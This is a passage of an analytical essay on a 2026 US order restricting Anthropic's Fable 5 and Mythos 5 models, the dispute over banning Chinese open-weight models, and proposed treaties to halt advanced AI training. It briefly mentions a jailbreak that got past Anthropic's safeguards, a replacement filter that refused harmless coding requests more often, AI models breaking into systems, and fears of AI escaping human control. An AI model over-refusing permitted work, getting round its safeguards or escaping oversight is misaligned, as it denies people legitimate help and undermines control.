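On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to an approved list of organisations. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the number at over 100 American companies and federal agencies. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing it, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

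In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases but also refused harmless coding requests more often. It also promised to give the government earlier access to new models and to provide staff to help with testing.

In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own assessment of the risk, according to S&P Global (2026). He said other agencies had not reviewed the order because the law did not require them to. Asked who had done the assessment, he pointed to the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. Yet Anthropic says that researchers from the same centre tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the centre's view of the safeguards does little to explain why the order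 was urgent.

### What people guessed

The table sorts the early explanations using the questions about secrecy and malice from the first section.

| Early explanation | Secrecy? | Malice? | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials overreacted to a minor jailbreak | No | No | Mostly supportive |
| The administration was punishing Anthropic | Yes, about the motive | Yes | Mixed |
| The United States was keeping the best AI for itself | No | No, only self-interest | Mostly against |
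| A competitor used the government to hurt Anthropic | Yes | Yes | None in favour |
| Officials got Amazon to supply a pretext | Yes | Not necessarily | A little in favour |

Anthropic offered the first explanation, calling the order a "misunderstanding". One poster quoted in thezvi imagined a senior official seeing a jailbreak for the first time and panicking. The short deadline, the lack of review by other agencies and the quick reversal fit a rushed decision. But the government's concern may still have been justified, since it lifted the order only after Anthropic changed its safeguards.

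The political explanation had an obvious basis. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to allow it to use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked in the Trump administration, wrote that he couldn't tell whether the order was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery". Sacks denied that the order was connected to the Pentagon dispute.

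Later evidence is mixed. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, so Anthropic was not the only company it restrained. But OpenAI received a request, while Anthropic received an order backed by criminal penalties. An official told The Information that the order was specific to Anthropic's response to the government's concerns, and another source complained to Axios of the company's "lack of seriousness". These remarks suggest that the company's attitude mattered, though they don't show that officials wanted revenge.

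European politicians mostly saw the order as an assertion of American power. Tom Tugendhat, a former British security minister, said it was "not a misunderstanding or a mistake" but the inevitable result of technology shaping warfare (Rennolds, 2026, *'Wake-up call'*). President Emmanuel Macron of France called it "in some regards strictly nationalist", the Grenada Chronicle reports. The French AI and Digital Council's note *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), published that month, described the order as an extension of the chip controls, meant partly to stop Chinese laboratories from distilling the models.

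On 15 June Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) revealed what Lutnick's letter said about China and Russia. This supports the council's general point about containment, but not its guess about distillation. Fable's return to users worldwide is evidence against a lasting policy of reserving the best models for Americans, although American organisations did get Mythos back first.

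Commercial favouritism came up mostly as a question. Axios asked why Amazon would do such damage to a company in which it had a large stake. That stake, at least $13 billion, makes deliberate sabotage unlikely. Sources also told Herrera and Nolan that Jassy had told Bessent he was worried about every leading laboratory's models.

The closest anyone came to alleging a secret plot was one online commenter, who guessed that officials had wanted the models offline for a reason they wouldn't admit and had gone to Amazon for an excuse. Two reports give this some support. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites an unnamed source who told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. The Washington Post reported that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency controls even before Fable's release. Trust had suffered after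 Anthropic added about 50 organisations to its list of Mythos users, including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China.

However, asking a large cloud provider to test a model is normal, and Anthropic confirmed that the bypass was real. If officials did have an undisclosed reason, the reporting suggests it was another security worry. The commenter's theory therefore resembles the one in the middle column of the Tern example, a conspiracy theory with thin but real evidence. It would have become a conspiratorial explanation if the commenter had treated the official denials as proof.

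### What those cut off did

Most users could wait or use something else, because Anthropic's other models stayed online. A Fortune headline suggested that the shutdown left an opening for cheaper Chinese models, but nobody seems to have published figures on how many customers switched. Geert Wilders, the Dutch far-right leader, posted that he wanted his Fable 5 back. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic.

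European Union officials held talks with the White House about access, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) reports that Macron led discussions at a G7 summit on 17 June on sharing advanced models through "trusted partners". These partners could be countries or companies, according to The National (2026).

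Many politicians also called for national or European AI programmes. Jordan Bardella, the leader of France's National Rally, wanted more support for the French developer Mistral. Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, reports that the German MEP Sergey Lagodinsky proposed pooling computing power with countries such as Canada, Australia and Singapore. The French council recommended reserving part of Europe's public computing power for frontier research and recruiting foreign engineers who had lost access to their own employers' models.

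These demands predated the order, but it strengthened them. On 3 June, nine days earlier, the European Commission had published a plan to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years. The Commission estimated that its wider technology package would need €422 billion in total investment, but did not settle who would pay. Mowshowitz pointed out that a European model would help in a cut-off only if it were substantially stronger than the American models still available. Sandra Wachter, an Oxford professor, doubted that closing a small gap in capability was worth a race, and preferred smaller, more efficient models.

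National programmes are lawful, so they are not rogue development. They could still make a later pause harder to agree on, because more countries would have advanced AI projects to give up.

### Was there any rule-breaking?

No public report describes anyone evading the order. Semafor reported that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group of using Amazon's jailbreak, but that would have happened before the shutdown. Semafor could not establish the basis for the suspicion.

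This is only weak evidence that people accepted the order. The models ran on servers that Anthropic and its cloud partners controlled, so once they were off, no foreign user could reach them. If Anthropic had kept them running for Americans, some foreigners would probably have borrowed accounts or lied about their nationality, as Anthropic says Chinese companies did to get access to Claude. The shutdown also lasted less than three weeks, which is little time to organise anything secret.

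Anthropic is the more interesting excluded developer. Its competitors went on selling models that could find the same flaws, and it had the chips, the staff and the finished model, so it already met step five of the chain. It complied within five hours, objected in public and sent engineers to Washington. It had strong reasons to behave well, since it faced criminal penalties and was preparing to sell shares to the public. The order did not stop it from training new models, so the case is weak evidence of how a company would react to a real pause.

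Some observers expected a quieter form of evasion. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, who disagree with Anthropic's regulatory strategy, warned that "arbitrary, unexplained" controls would make companies delay new models, according to R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation* (2026). The chip analyst Dylan Patel suggested, perhaps as a joke, that OpenAI should play down its next model to avoid the same treatment. OpenAI instead showed its next models to the government before release. But a company that did hide what its models could do would leave little public trace.

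### Guessing without reasons

Without an official explanation, people tended to interpret the order through their existing worries. European politicians talked about dependence on America, and some of Anthropic's critics said the company had asked for regulation and deserved what it got. This fits an earlier finding by Marchlewska and colleagues that people who want clear answers are drawn to conspiracy theories mainly when they are uncertain and a suspicious story comes easily to mind. Anthropic's real quarrel with the Pentagon provided such a story. Others accepted not knowing, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants a halt to advanced AI and said it was too early to tell whether the order would turn out well.

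The lack of official information also left room for ordinary mistakes. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) linked the order to a different jailbreak, posted on X on 10 June. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) corrected a report that Fable had returned around 18 June, some versions of which claimed it had returned with nationality checks. If the government had briefly stated on the first evening what kind of risk it saw and what would end the order, it could have ruled out several of these guesses without revealing how the jailbreak worked.

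None of this shows how common any belief was. LiVanGy's *Anthropic Responds to US Government Directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that a discussion on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, drew nearly 2,000 comments within hours. Anthropic said it had deployed Fable to hundreds of millions of people. Even if a different Fable user wrote each comment, the commenters would make up at most about one in 100,000 users.

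The people who post are also unrepresentative of users as a whole. Suppose that 1 percent of a million users suspect a plot. If 5 percent of them post about it, but only 0.05 percent of the other users post anything, the suspicious users write 500 posts and everyone else writes 495. A reader would conclude that about half of all users suspected a plot. Newsletter writers and reporters then pick the most striking posts, often the same ones. Ball's line about lawfare, for example, appeared in both Fortune and Mowshowitz's newsletter.

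The bias can also run the other way. One person familiar with the matter told Axios that companies "will not screw with the White House", and an executive who feared receiving the next letter would have had good reason to keep any suspicions private. A confidential survey of developers that weekend, repeated after the reasons came out, could have measured both the suspicion and how much of it the explanation removed, but nobody appears to have run one.

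## The dispute over restricting open-weight models

The Fable order shut off a model that ran on its maker's own servers. Five weeks later, US officials were considering restrictions on Chinese models that anyone could download and that many American start-ups depended on. Critics openly alleged regulatory capture, saying the restrictions would mainly protect Anthropic and OpenAI from cheaper competition. Both companies did stand to gain from such restrictions.

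### Earlier accusations

In 2024 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen said that Biden administration officials had told him in meetings that they would "not allow there to be AI startups". *On Kimi K3*, a post in the newsletter thezvi, calls this a "famously bizarre delusion" but gives no evidence of what the officials said. They may have predicted that only a few companies could afford to train leading models, and Andreessen may have taken this as a statement of policy.

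No federal rule banned AI start-ups before the administration left office, but that doesn't prove that nobody proposed one. The agencies behind the Clipper chip, for example, privately recommended legislation that never passed.

David Sacks, the White House adviser who later defended the Fable order, accused Anthropic of regulatory capture in 2025, and the company rejected the accusation. In July 2026, he and others made a similar argument that closer scrutiny of open-weight models could entrench the largest companies by making it harder for competitors to release models, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026).

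### Kimi K3 and the threat of a ban

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and promised to publish its weights by 27 July. The model scored close to the best American ones on many tests. Moonshot had not submitted it to the White House for a voluntary 30-day review before release.

Four days later, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that the administration might ban the most advanced Chinese models. In 2025 the Commerce Department had considered putting several Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, which would have barred Americans from accessing their models without a licence. The White House had also considered requiring American companies that hosted Chinese models to guarantee the models' security and accept liability for any breach. Officials who worried about stifling innovation blocked these plans.

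The start-ups responded quickly. On 22 July nearly 200 companies, including the start-up investor Y Combinator and the privacy company Proton, wrote to President Trump, Commerce Secretary Lutnick and Michael Kratsios, the White House science director. Writing as the newly formed Little Tech Association, they asked for targeted safeguards instead of a broad ban, which they warned would kill hundreds of start-ups and hand the market to Anthropic and OpenAI (Constantin, 2026, *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI*).

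Larger companies joined the dispute on 24 July with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Its signatories argued that open-weight models lower costs, increase competition and let customers keep control of their data. They conceded that the models carry "real and distinct risks", because a developer cannot recall the weights after releasing them. But they thought that defenders against cyberattacks needed models as capable as the attackers', and that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure.

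The letter began with 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, pointed out that the most prominent companies missing were OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which would gain most from a crackdown. OpenAI and Google signed within days, and by 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) describes Anthropic as the only frontier laboratory that declined to sign.

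Two of the three closed laboratories signed a public letter against banning open models, which is weak evidence that the three were not working together to get them banned. It is weak because signing is easy and a company can lobby for something different in private. Two days before the letter appeared, Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models.

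The signatories had commercial interests too. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, notes that Nvidia sells the chips that people need to run open models. Replit builds coding tools on other companies' models, so it benefits from low prices, and its president said he welcomed the price pressure from China. OpenAI may have worried that the government would decide which models companies could offer, as it had with Fable. Nearly everyone in this dispute profited from their position, so showing that someone did doesn't help much in deciding who is right.

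### Anthropic's explanation

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July in a statement published by Anthropic. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and that less dangerous ones were a public good. He acknowledged that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would protect American AI companies from competition, but wrote that this "has never been my goal".

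Amodei mainly feared that an authoritarian government would build more powerful models than the United States and use them for military dominance or repression. That danger does not depend on whether the weights are public, and the most dangerous model might be one that a government trained in secret for its army and security services. He also feared that people would use models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. Open-weight models may be riskier here, but the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses, so banning those businesses from using the models would achieve little.

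He supported three other measures:

- keeping powerful chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, and cracking down on smuggling;
- deterring large-scale distillation of American models;
- requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed.

Amodei also disagreed with the signatories about defence. He gave the example of biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while producing and distributing a vaccine would take years. In that case, giving attackers and defenders the same model would not give them an equal chance.

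This explanation is coherent, but all three measures could also help Anthropic commercially. Chip controls slow its Chinese competitors, action against distillation protects its investment in Claude, and mandatory tests could be harder for open-weight developers to pass. The Next Web observed that Anthropic was the only company in the argument with a direct commercial grievance, because the White House had accused Moonshot of distilling Fable, but added that this did not make the safety case wrong.

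Accounts also conflict about what the leading laboratories do in private. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, cites a source whom Axios described as close to the Trump administration. The source said that leading laboratories or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months. If Anthropic were one of those laboratories, Amodei's statement would be false. But the source named no company, and "allies" could include people the laboratories don't control. The administration was also divided over the issue, so the source may have wanted to discredit the other side.

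### Lambert's version of the accusation

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, made a more careful accusation before Kimi K3 appeared. He argued in *6 months to live for open models* (Lambert, 2026) that Anthropic's campaign against distillation had become "the definition of regulatory capture". Anthropic was publishing accusations against Chinese companies and writing to politicians, and it would gain considerable economic security if the government banned those companies' models. Lambert thought the campaign might have begun with a genuine business concern. He also wrote that he did not blame Anthropic's employees, though he suspected that people who expect to become very rich find it easy to believe in their company's mission.

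Lambert argued that products built on open models depend on those models continuing to improve, so cutting off the Chinese developers would gradually ruin the American companies that rely on them. He also criticised Anthropic for sharing little technical evidence and combining it with policy recommendations, when it could have presented the facts and let others decide. He asked why Anthropic couldn't use its models to stop unauthorised access if they were as powerful as it claimed.

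The last point is weaker than it looks, because a company can have a very capable model and still struggle to tell a fraudulent customer from an honest one, especially when the fraudulent customer asks ordinary questions. American companies got better at blocking distillation later in the year, which suggests that they could have done more earlier, but not that they had lied about the difficulty.

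Lambert's position also contains a tension. According to Uren, Lambert thinks people overstate the effect of distillation and that it is becoming less important. If so, stopping it should do only modest damage to Chinese models, and the greater threat to American start-ups would come from the punishment for it. On 23 July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table", and either could make it hard to do any business with a company such as Moonshot. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) makes the related objection that, by the government's own account, the misconduct consisted of fraudulent access and smuggled chips, neither of which requires anyone to release open weights.

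Amodei and Lambert both opposed a ban but still disagreed strongly, partly because Amodei was describing the rules he wanted and Lambert what he expected the government to do with Anthropic's accusations.

### Dean Ball and deliberate uncertainty

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, had recently joined OpenAI to run a team on long-term policy. In a 17 July post about Kimi K3, he guessed that the administration would eventually see that its best strategy was to "create large amounts of regulatory risk" around Chinese open-weight models. It would not need to ban them, because agencies could issue informal warnings, such as a Federal Reserve bulletin about possible backdoors (hidden ways into a system), until banks and other regulated companies stopped using the models. "It needn't be that well justified," he wrote.

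Glenn writes in *Build an American Third-Path for AI* that Sacks hinted Ball was seeking regulatory capture for OpenAI. Sacks also thought the scheme would violate the rule of law and backfire by subjecting American laboratories to approvals that Beijing would ignore. Ball replied that several government departments had already blocked their employees from using Chinese AI, on grounds he considered poorly justified. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, called Ball the AI industry's "supreme village idiot" and added that Congress had restricted only some uses of DeepSeek, through the democratic process.

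According to thezvi, Ball was making a prediction rather than a recommendation. Ball's earlier writing supports this reading, since he had defended open-source AI for years, and in the same post he said he might personally be fine with the release of a model that carried this level of risk. But he also discussed how much uncertainty would be too much, warning that start-ups would go to "sketchier providers" if large cloud companies stopped hosting the models. This reads like practical advice, and thezvi accepts that the post was also a subtle hint about how to bring about what it predicted. Sacks's suspicion of a commercial motive was therefore understandable, but the post is poor evidence for it, because someone secretly arranging an advantage for an employer would be unlikely to publish the method.

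The policy Ball described would fit the neutral definition of a conspiracy if officials privately agreed to issue warnings they knew were weakly supported. A founder who called those warnings a pretext would then be right but have trouble proving it. This scenario was not entirely hypothetical, as another source told Axios about a push within the government to publicise possible backdoors and poor security in Chinese models. Those officials may have been sincerely worried, and some of the models may have real flaws. But a founder who had read Ball's post would have reason to distrust even an honest warning, unless the agency published enough evidence for others to check it.

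The reaction also made people less willing to speak openly. Ball said the hostility had made it effectively impossible to write as he used to, because readers now treated his posts as commercial speech. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, said it would be a shame if such discussions moved mostly to private channels. If they do, outsiders will know less about what people at the laboratories think and will have more reason to distrust them.

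### Three claims compared

The table applies the questions from the Tern example to three claims. One is Sacks's warning in August that voluntary standards would eventually become mandatory and could put open models at a disadvantage, reported in Benzinga's *David Sacks Calls AI Regulation a 'Trojan Horse'* (2026). He was responding to proposals for an AI equivalent of FINRA, the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had suggested such a body in July.

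| | Lambert: the distillation campaign is regulatory capture | Sacks: AI standards are a "Trojan horse" | Andreessen: officials planned not to allow AI start-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy? | No | Yes, about the purpose | Yes, in private meetings |
| Malice? | No, only self-interest | Not necessarily | Not necessarily |
| Evidence | Anthropic's public posts and letters, and what it would gain | A forecast about how voluntary rules develop | His own account of what officials told him |
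| What should change the speaker's mind? | Support from Anthropic for remedies that leave its rivals in business | Standards that open models can meet | Notes or testimony from other people at the meetings |

Lambert is making an ordinary complaint about regulatory capture. He could be wrong about Anthropic's motives, but his complaint doesn't depend on a secret plan, and the letters and posts he objects to are public.

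Andreessen's claim is a conspiracy theory with thin but real evidence. He says he was present, which makes him a better source than someone repeating a rumour. However, he invests in start-ups, and his firm, Andreessen Horowitz, signed the July letter.

Sacks's claim is harder to classify. The prediction is plausible, since voluntary standards do sometimes become law. The allegation of a hidden purpose is less convincing, because some supporters of testing, including Amodei on Anthropic's website, openly say they want it to be mandatory. The trap metaphor also makes the claim hard to disprove. If the standards were still voluntary after five years, a believer could say the trap had not yet closed. Sacks could make the claim easier to test by saying when he expects the standards to become mandatory and which open models they would block.

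None of these explanations is clearly conspiratorial, but thezvi accuses a group of developers and investors of something close to conspiratorial thinking. It says they treat any suggestion that the government might discourage Chinese models as attempted regulatory capture, and that no capability would change their minds. This opponent's description doesn't fit the signatories of the July letter, who accepted protections against "real and demonstrated harms". It may fit some of the people who attacked Ball online, but a few hostile replies don't show how common that attitude is.

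### Can a self-serving rule be justified?

A rule that helps a large company may also make people safer. Suppose a mandatory safety test costs $5 million. That is 0.05 percent of a year's revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion, but half the revenue of a start-up that takes in $10 million. The large company might support the test partly for this reason. But the test could still be worth having if it prevents a serious attack. The government could also pay for it or exempt small developers. Amodei said he was encouraged by industry proposals to exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities.

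An exemption would not remove the disadvantage for developers of powerful open models. When officials objected to Fable, Anthropic trained a new filter and put the model back online. An open-weight developer can add a filter too, but users can remove it. Uren cites research from May 2026 showing that people can quickly remove safeguards from open-weight models. A test of whether a model was still safe after users removed its safeguards would therefore be much harder for open models to pass, even if nobody had designed it to exclude them.

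Whether that would be unfair depends on how dangerous the models are. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in July that open models released in the spring were four to seven months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks. The writer thezvi guessed that there was about a 10 percent chance that people would regret the release of Kimi K3, and a 2 percent chance that it would prove a serious mistake. A 2 percent risk might be acceptable for one model with large benefits, but if ten similar releases each carried that risk independently, the chance of at least one serious mistake would be about 18 percent. Later models will probably be more dangerous.

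Open models also have safety benefits. The Hugging Face responders used GLM-5.2 to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from a break-in by OpenAI models, in hours rather than the usual days. Researchers can also study open models more freely. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to all the Chinese models would be a big problem for research. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, expected the release of Kimi K3's weights to have a vast range of positive effects as well as unforeseen ones.

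The proposed ban on business use compares poorly with testing. As Amodei and Lambert both pointed out, it would protect closed laboratories from competition but do little to stop criminals or foreign governments, who could download the same weights elsewhere. Testing every capable model, as Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* recommends, would at least apply to American models too. But testing would reduce misuse only if it kept dangerous weights from being published anywhere, and Amodei accepted that effective testing would need China's cooperation.

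Anthropic's support for slower development is some evidence that its safety concerns are sincere. On 28 July it joined more than 1,100 employees of AI companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta in asking the US government to help develop tools to "deliberately pace" frontier AI. Slowing frontier development would limit Anthropic's own growth. But it could also preserve the lead of whichever company was ahead, so a suspicious competitor would not find Anthropic's support conclusive.

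Critics of closed laboratories want help from the government too. Ball wrote that while he was in office, many self-described accelerationists lobbied him for a federally funded data centre costing at least $10 billion, so that start-ups could train models cheaply and give them away. The signatories of the July letter asked for more computing power for start-ups and researchers. Such spending might well be in the public interest, but it would also benefit the companies asking for it.

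### Letters, lobbying and lawful releases

The critics used alarming language but recommended lawful action. Lambert wrote of a "policy death spiral" and thought the United States was rushing towards dystopia. He proposed building a coalition, lobbying the government and persuading an American company to release a competitive open model. Glenn also wanted more American open models, which companies could release in stages as they gathered evidence about safety. Thinking Machines, an American laboratory, had just published its first general-purpose open-weight model.

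The start-ups had little reason to feel politically helpless, because they had powerful allies. On 12 July, Lambert complained that open models lacked a central economic champion. Twelve days later, Nvidia's chief executive defended open models in his first post on X, which drew more than 11 million views. As in the encryption dispute, critics of the government could see some of the country's largest companies arguing for the same thing. A single start-up with an unpopular complaint would be in a much weaker position.

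The campaign may also have worked. In early August the White House published an AI framework that left out open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). However, the framework relied on developers to cooperate voluntarily, so it was never well suited to controlling Chinese laboratories, and the White House might have left out open models even without the letters.

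The July dispute does not show whether people who believe in regulatory capture will break the law, because the proposed ban never took effect and the start-ups could still legally use Chinese models. If the government had banned the models, some companies might have kept using them in secret, and many could have afforded to. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up about 1.4 terabytes when compressed to four bits each. That would fit in the memory of 18 H100 chips, though running the model well would take more. The model is much too large for a home computer, but a funded start-up could rent the chips, and it would need far fewer than the 10,000 or so relevant to training a frontier model.

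Most of these hypothetical violators would not be very dangerous. A start-up that secretly used Kimi K3 to write software would be breaking the law to save money, and the model would already be available to anyone with worse intentions. But its founder would have an unusually good excuse, because both the leading critic of Anthropic's campaign and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said publicly that a ban would do little for safety. Amodei had also acknowledged that it would protect American AI companies from competition.

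## How a halt to advanced AI could be designed to lower the risk

A ban on Chinese open-weight models would have left America's closed laboratories free to continue. A halt to all advanced training would stop those laboratories too, which removes the most obvious complaint, that they were exempt, but it would shut out many more people at once. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for such a halt in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and fear that AI much smarter than people would escape human control and cause human extinction. They accept that the political will for a treaty does not exist, but their draft is specific enough to show whom a halt would exclude and how it would treat them.

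### What the treaty would forbid

The draft measures training runs in floating-point operations, the individual arithmetic steps a chip performs. The table uses the draft's estimates of how long each run would take.

| Size of training run | Rule | Time on 16 H100 chips | Time on 10,000 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed | Up to a week | Up to 17 minutes |
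| From 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve | A week to two years | 17 minutes to 28 hours |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned | Over two years | Over 28 hours |

The ban would cover training runs smaller than those used for some existing models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, roughly three times the limit. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They also cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a run at the limit two years from now would produce a model as capable as one trained today with nine times as much computation, or about three times what DeepSeek-V3 used.

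This trend is also why they would ban some research, a step they admit is "controversial and normally a bad idea". If it continued, a training run that needs 10,000 chips now would need only 16 in about six years. The treaty would therefore forbid research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training across scattered sites to avoid monitoring, and on faster AI chips. Anyone with more than 16 H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep them in a declared and monitored building.

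The United States and China would lead an Executive Council, and each would have a veto. A technical body would run the treaty from day to day. Inspectors, cameras and measurements of power use would show how known chips were being used, while intelligence agencies and whistleblowers would look for hidden projects. A country would have 24 hours to let inspectors into a suspected site.

Scher and colleagues suggest introducing the halt in stages. The two governments would begin by issuing a joint declaration and tracking chips, then exchange confidential yearly reports and give notice of large training runs. The treaty would take effect only after they had negotiated limits and tested ways of checking them. Later stages would deal with the safety problems and eventually allow superintelligence.

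Introducing the halt in stages would let developers see whether the checks worked before they lost anything. It would also give them years of warning. Zimmermann released PGP early because he expected a ban, and an AI company could likewise publish its weights or stockpile chips while governments were still negotiating.

### Whom it would exclude

The leading laboratories would lose the most. They could keep selling their existing models, but they could not train better ones. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 research staff. Countries that refused to sign would struggle to buy AI chips.

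The treaty would let people keep using the 50 to 100 models that had already been trained with more than 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025, but a newcomer such as Tern, the invented start-up, could not lawfully use that much computation to train a competitor. The same limit would apply to everyone, but it would protect the companies that had already passed it, so step one of the chain would hold for newcomers.

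Excluded developers could still do a lot of lawful work. They could train small models freely and medium-sized ones with approval, run existing models for customers, and research specific uses such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and climate modelling. The technical body could also allow larger runs for purposes it judged safe, such as self-driving cars.

Researchers would get some explanation of the rules. Each country would have an agency that kept in touch with those working near the boundary and told them which topics were off limits, and the technical body would answer questions. But either the American or the Chinese inspector could refuse a medium-sized training run, and the draft doesn't require them to give a reason.

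The low limits also mean that many more people could carry out step five. At the 2025 price, 100 H100s would cost about $3 million and could reach the banned level in roughly four months. Scher and colleagues think that clusters smaller than this may be quite hard to find. A well-funded start-up could therefore break the treaty with a hundredth of the 10,000 chips mentioned earlier. The resulting model would probably be harmless at first, because Scher and colleagues set the limit below the level they considered dangerous in 2025, but the danger would grow as training methods improved.

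### Limits proposed by the laboratories

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI suggested something much looser in *People must remain in control of the future*, which supports building smarter AI but with limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Laboratories would agree on a series of thresholds and show that they had enough safeguards before crossing each one. According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), the company thinks the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. OpenAI did not say where that threshold should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules.

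OpenAI's preferred measure is perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts text. It equals *e* raised to the average negative logarithm of the probabilities the model gave to the pieces of text that came next. A model that gives every correct piece a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, while a better model that gives each a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), publishing Anthropic's own figures and offering to work on shared measures. But Kaplan pointed out that perplexity does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to write code and solve science problems, and so misses much of what makes models capable. Kaplan also argued that a perplexity limit would be easy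 for companies to game and would push them to do more reinforcement learning.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated that among open-weight models with the same perplexity, scores on a general index of ability rose 52 percent as fast as those of the best open-weight models (95 percent confidence interval 35 to 75). If closed models behave the same way, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a perplexity limit would slow progress rather than halt it, and progress that now takes a year would take about 23 months.

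This proposal could disadvantage newcomers less than the treaty would. If the first threshold were above today's best models, newcomers could catch up with the leaders before anyone had to stop. But an agreement among leading companies to slow down looks rather like a cartel to everyone else, and would need outside checks to be credible. Even sharing the figures has a drawback. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledging that publishing them gives competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands.

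### Giving reasons

Publishing a regulator's reasons should weaken step three, belief in a plot, because founders would have less need to guess why it acted. The order against Fable 5 came with no explanation, which left people to assume whatever they already feared.

The best evidence comes from workplaces. *To Justify or Excuse?* (Shaw, Wild and Colquitt, 2003) combined 54 samples from studies of how people react to explanations of decisions. People given an explanation thought the decision was fairer and were less inclined to retaliate, particularly when the outcome was bad for them.

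*Employee Theft as a Reaction to Underpayment Inequity* (Greenberg, 1990) studied a manufacturer that cut pay by 15 percent for ten weeks at two of its plants. Managers explained the cut at length and expressed regret at one plant, but announced it only briefly at the other. Theft rose more at the plant with the brief announcement. This is closer to rogue development than most research on conspiracy belief, because the workers lost something and some broke a rule in response. But with only two affected plants, some other difference between them could explain the result.

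Shaw and colleagues also found that excuses worked better than justifications. Decision-makers who give an excuse say they had no real choice, while those who give a justification say their choice was right. A government that halts AI has chosen to do so, so it can honestly offer only a justification. Many developers will reject it because they don't think superintelligence is dangerous, though they might accept that the government is sincere.

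Detailed reasons can also be dangerous. If a regulator explains that it banned a new training method because the method makes powerful models ten times cheaper, rogue developers learn what to try. It would be safer for the regulator to publish only the type of risk, who assessed it, how confident they were and what would change the decision. Independent reviewers with security clearances could read the withheld details, just as most members of the National Research Council's encryption committee read classified material in the 1990s. Some developers would distrust the reviewers too, but a committee that sometimes publicly disagreed with the government would be harder to dismiss.

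### Correcting false beliefs

Governments could also try to change the minds of people who already suspect a plot, but this is difficult. *The Efficacy of Interventions in Reducing Belief in Conspiracy Theories* (O'Mahony et al., 2023) reviewed 25 studies with 7,179 participants and found that most interventions had small effects or none. *Prevention Is Better than Cure* (Jolley and Douglas, 2017) found that, in experiments on vaccine conspiracy theories, counterarguments protected people's willingness to vaccinate only if they read them before the conspiracy theories. This suggests that giving reasons on the day a restriction starts may work better than giving them later.

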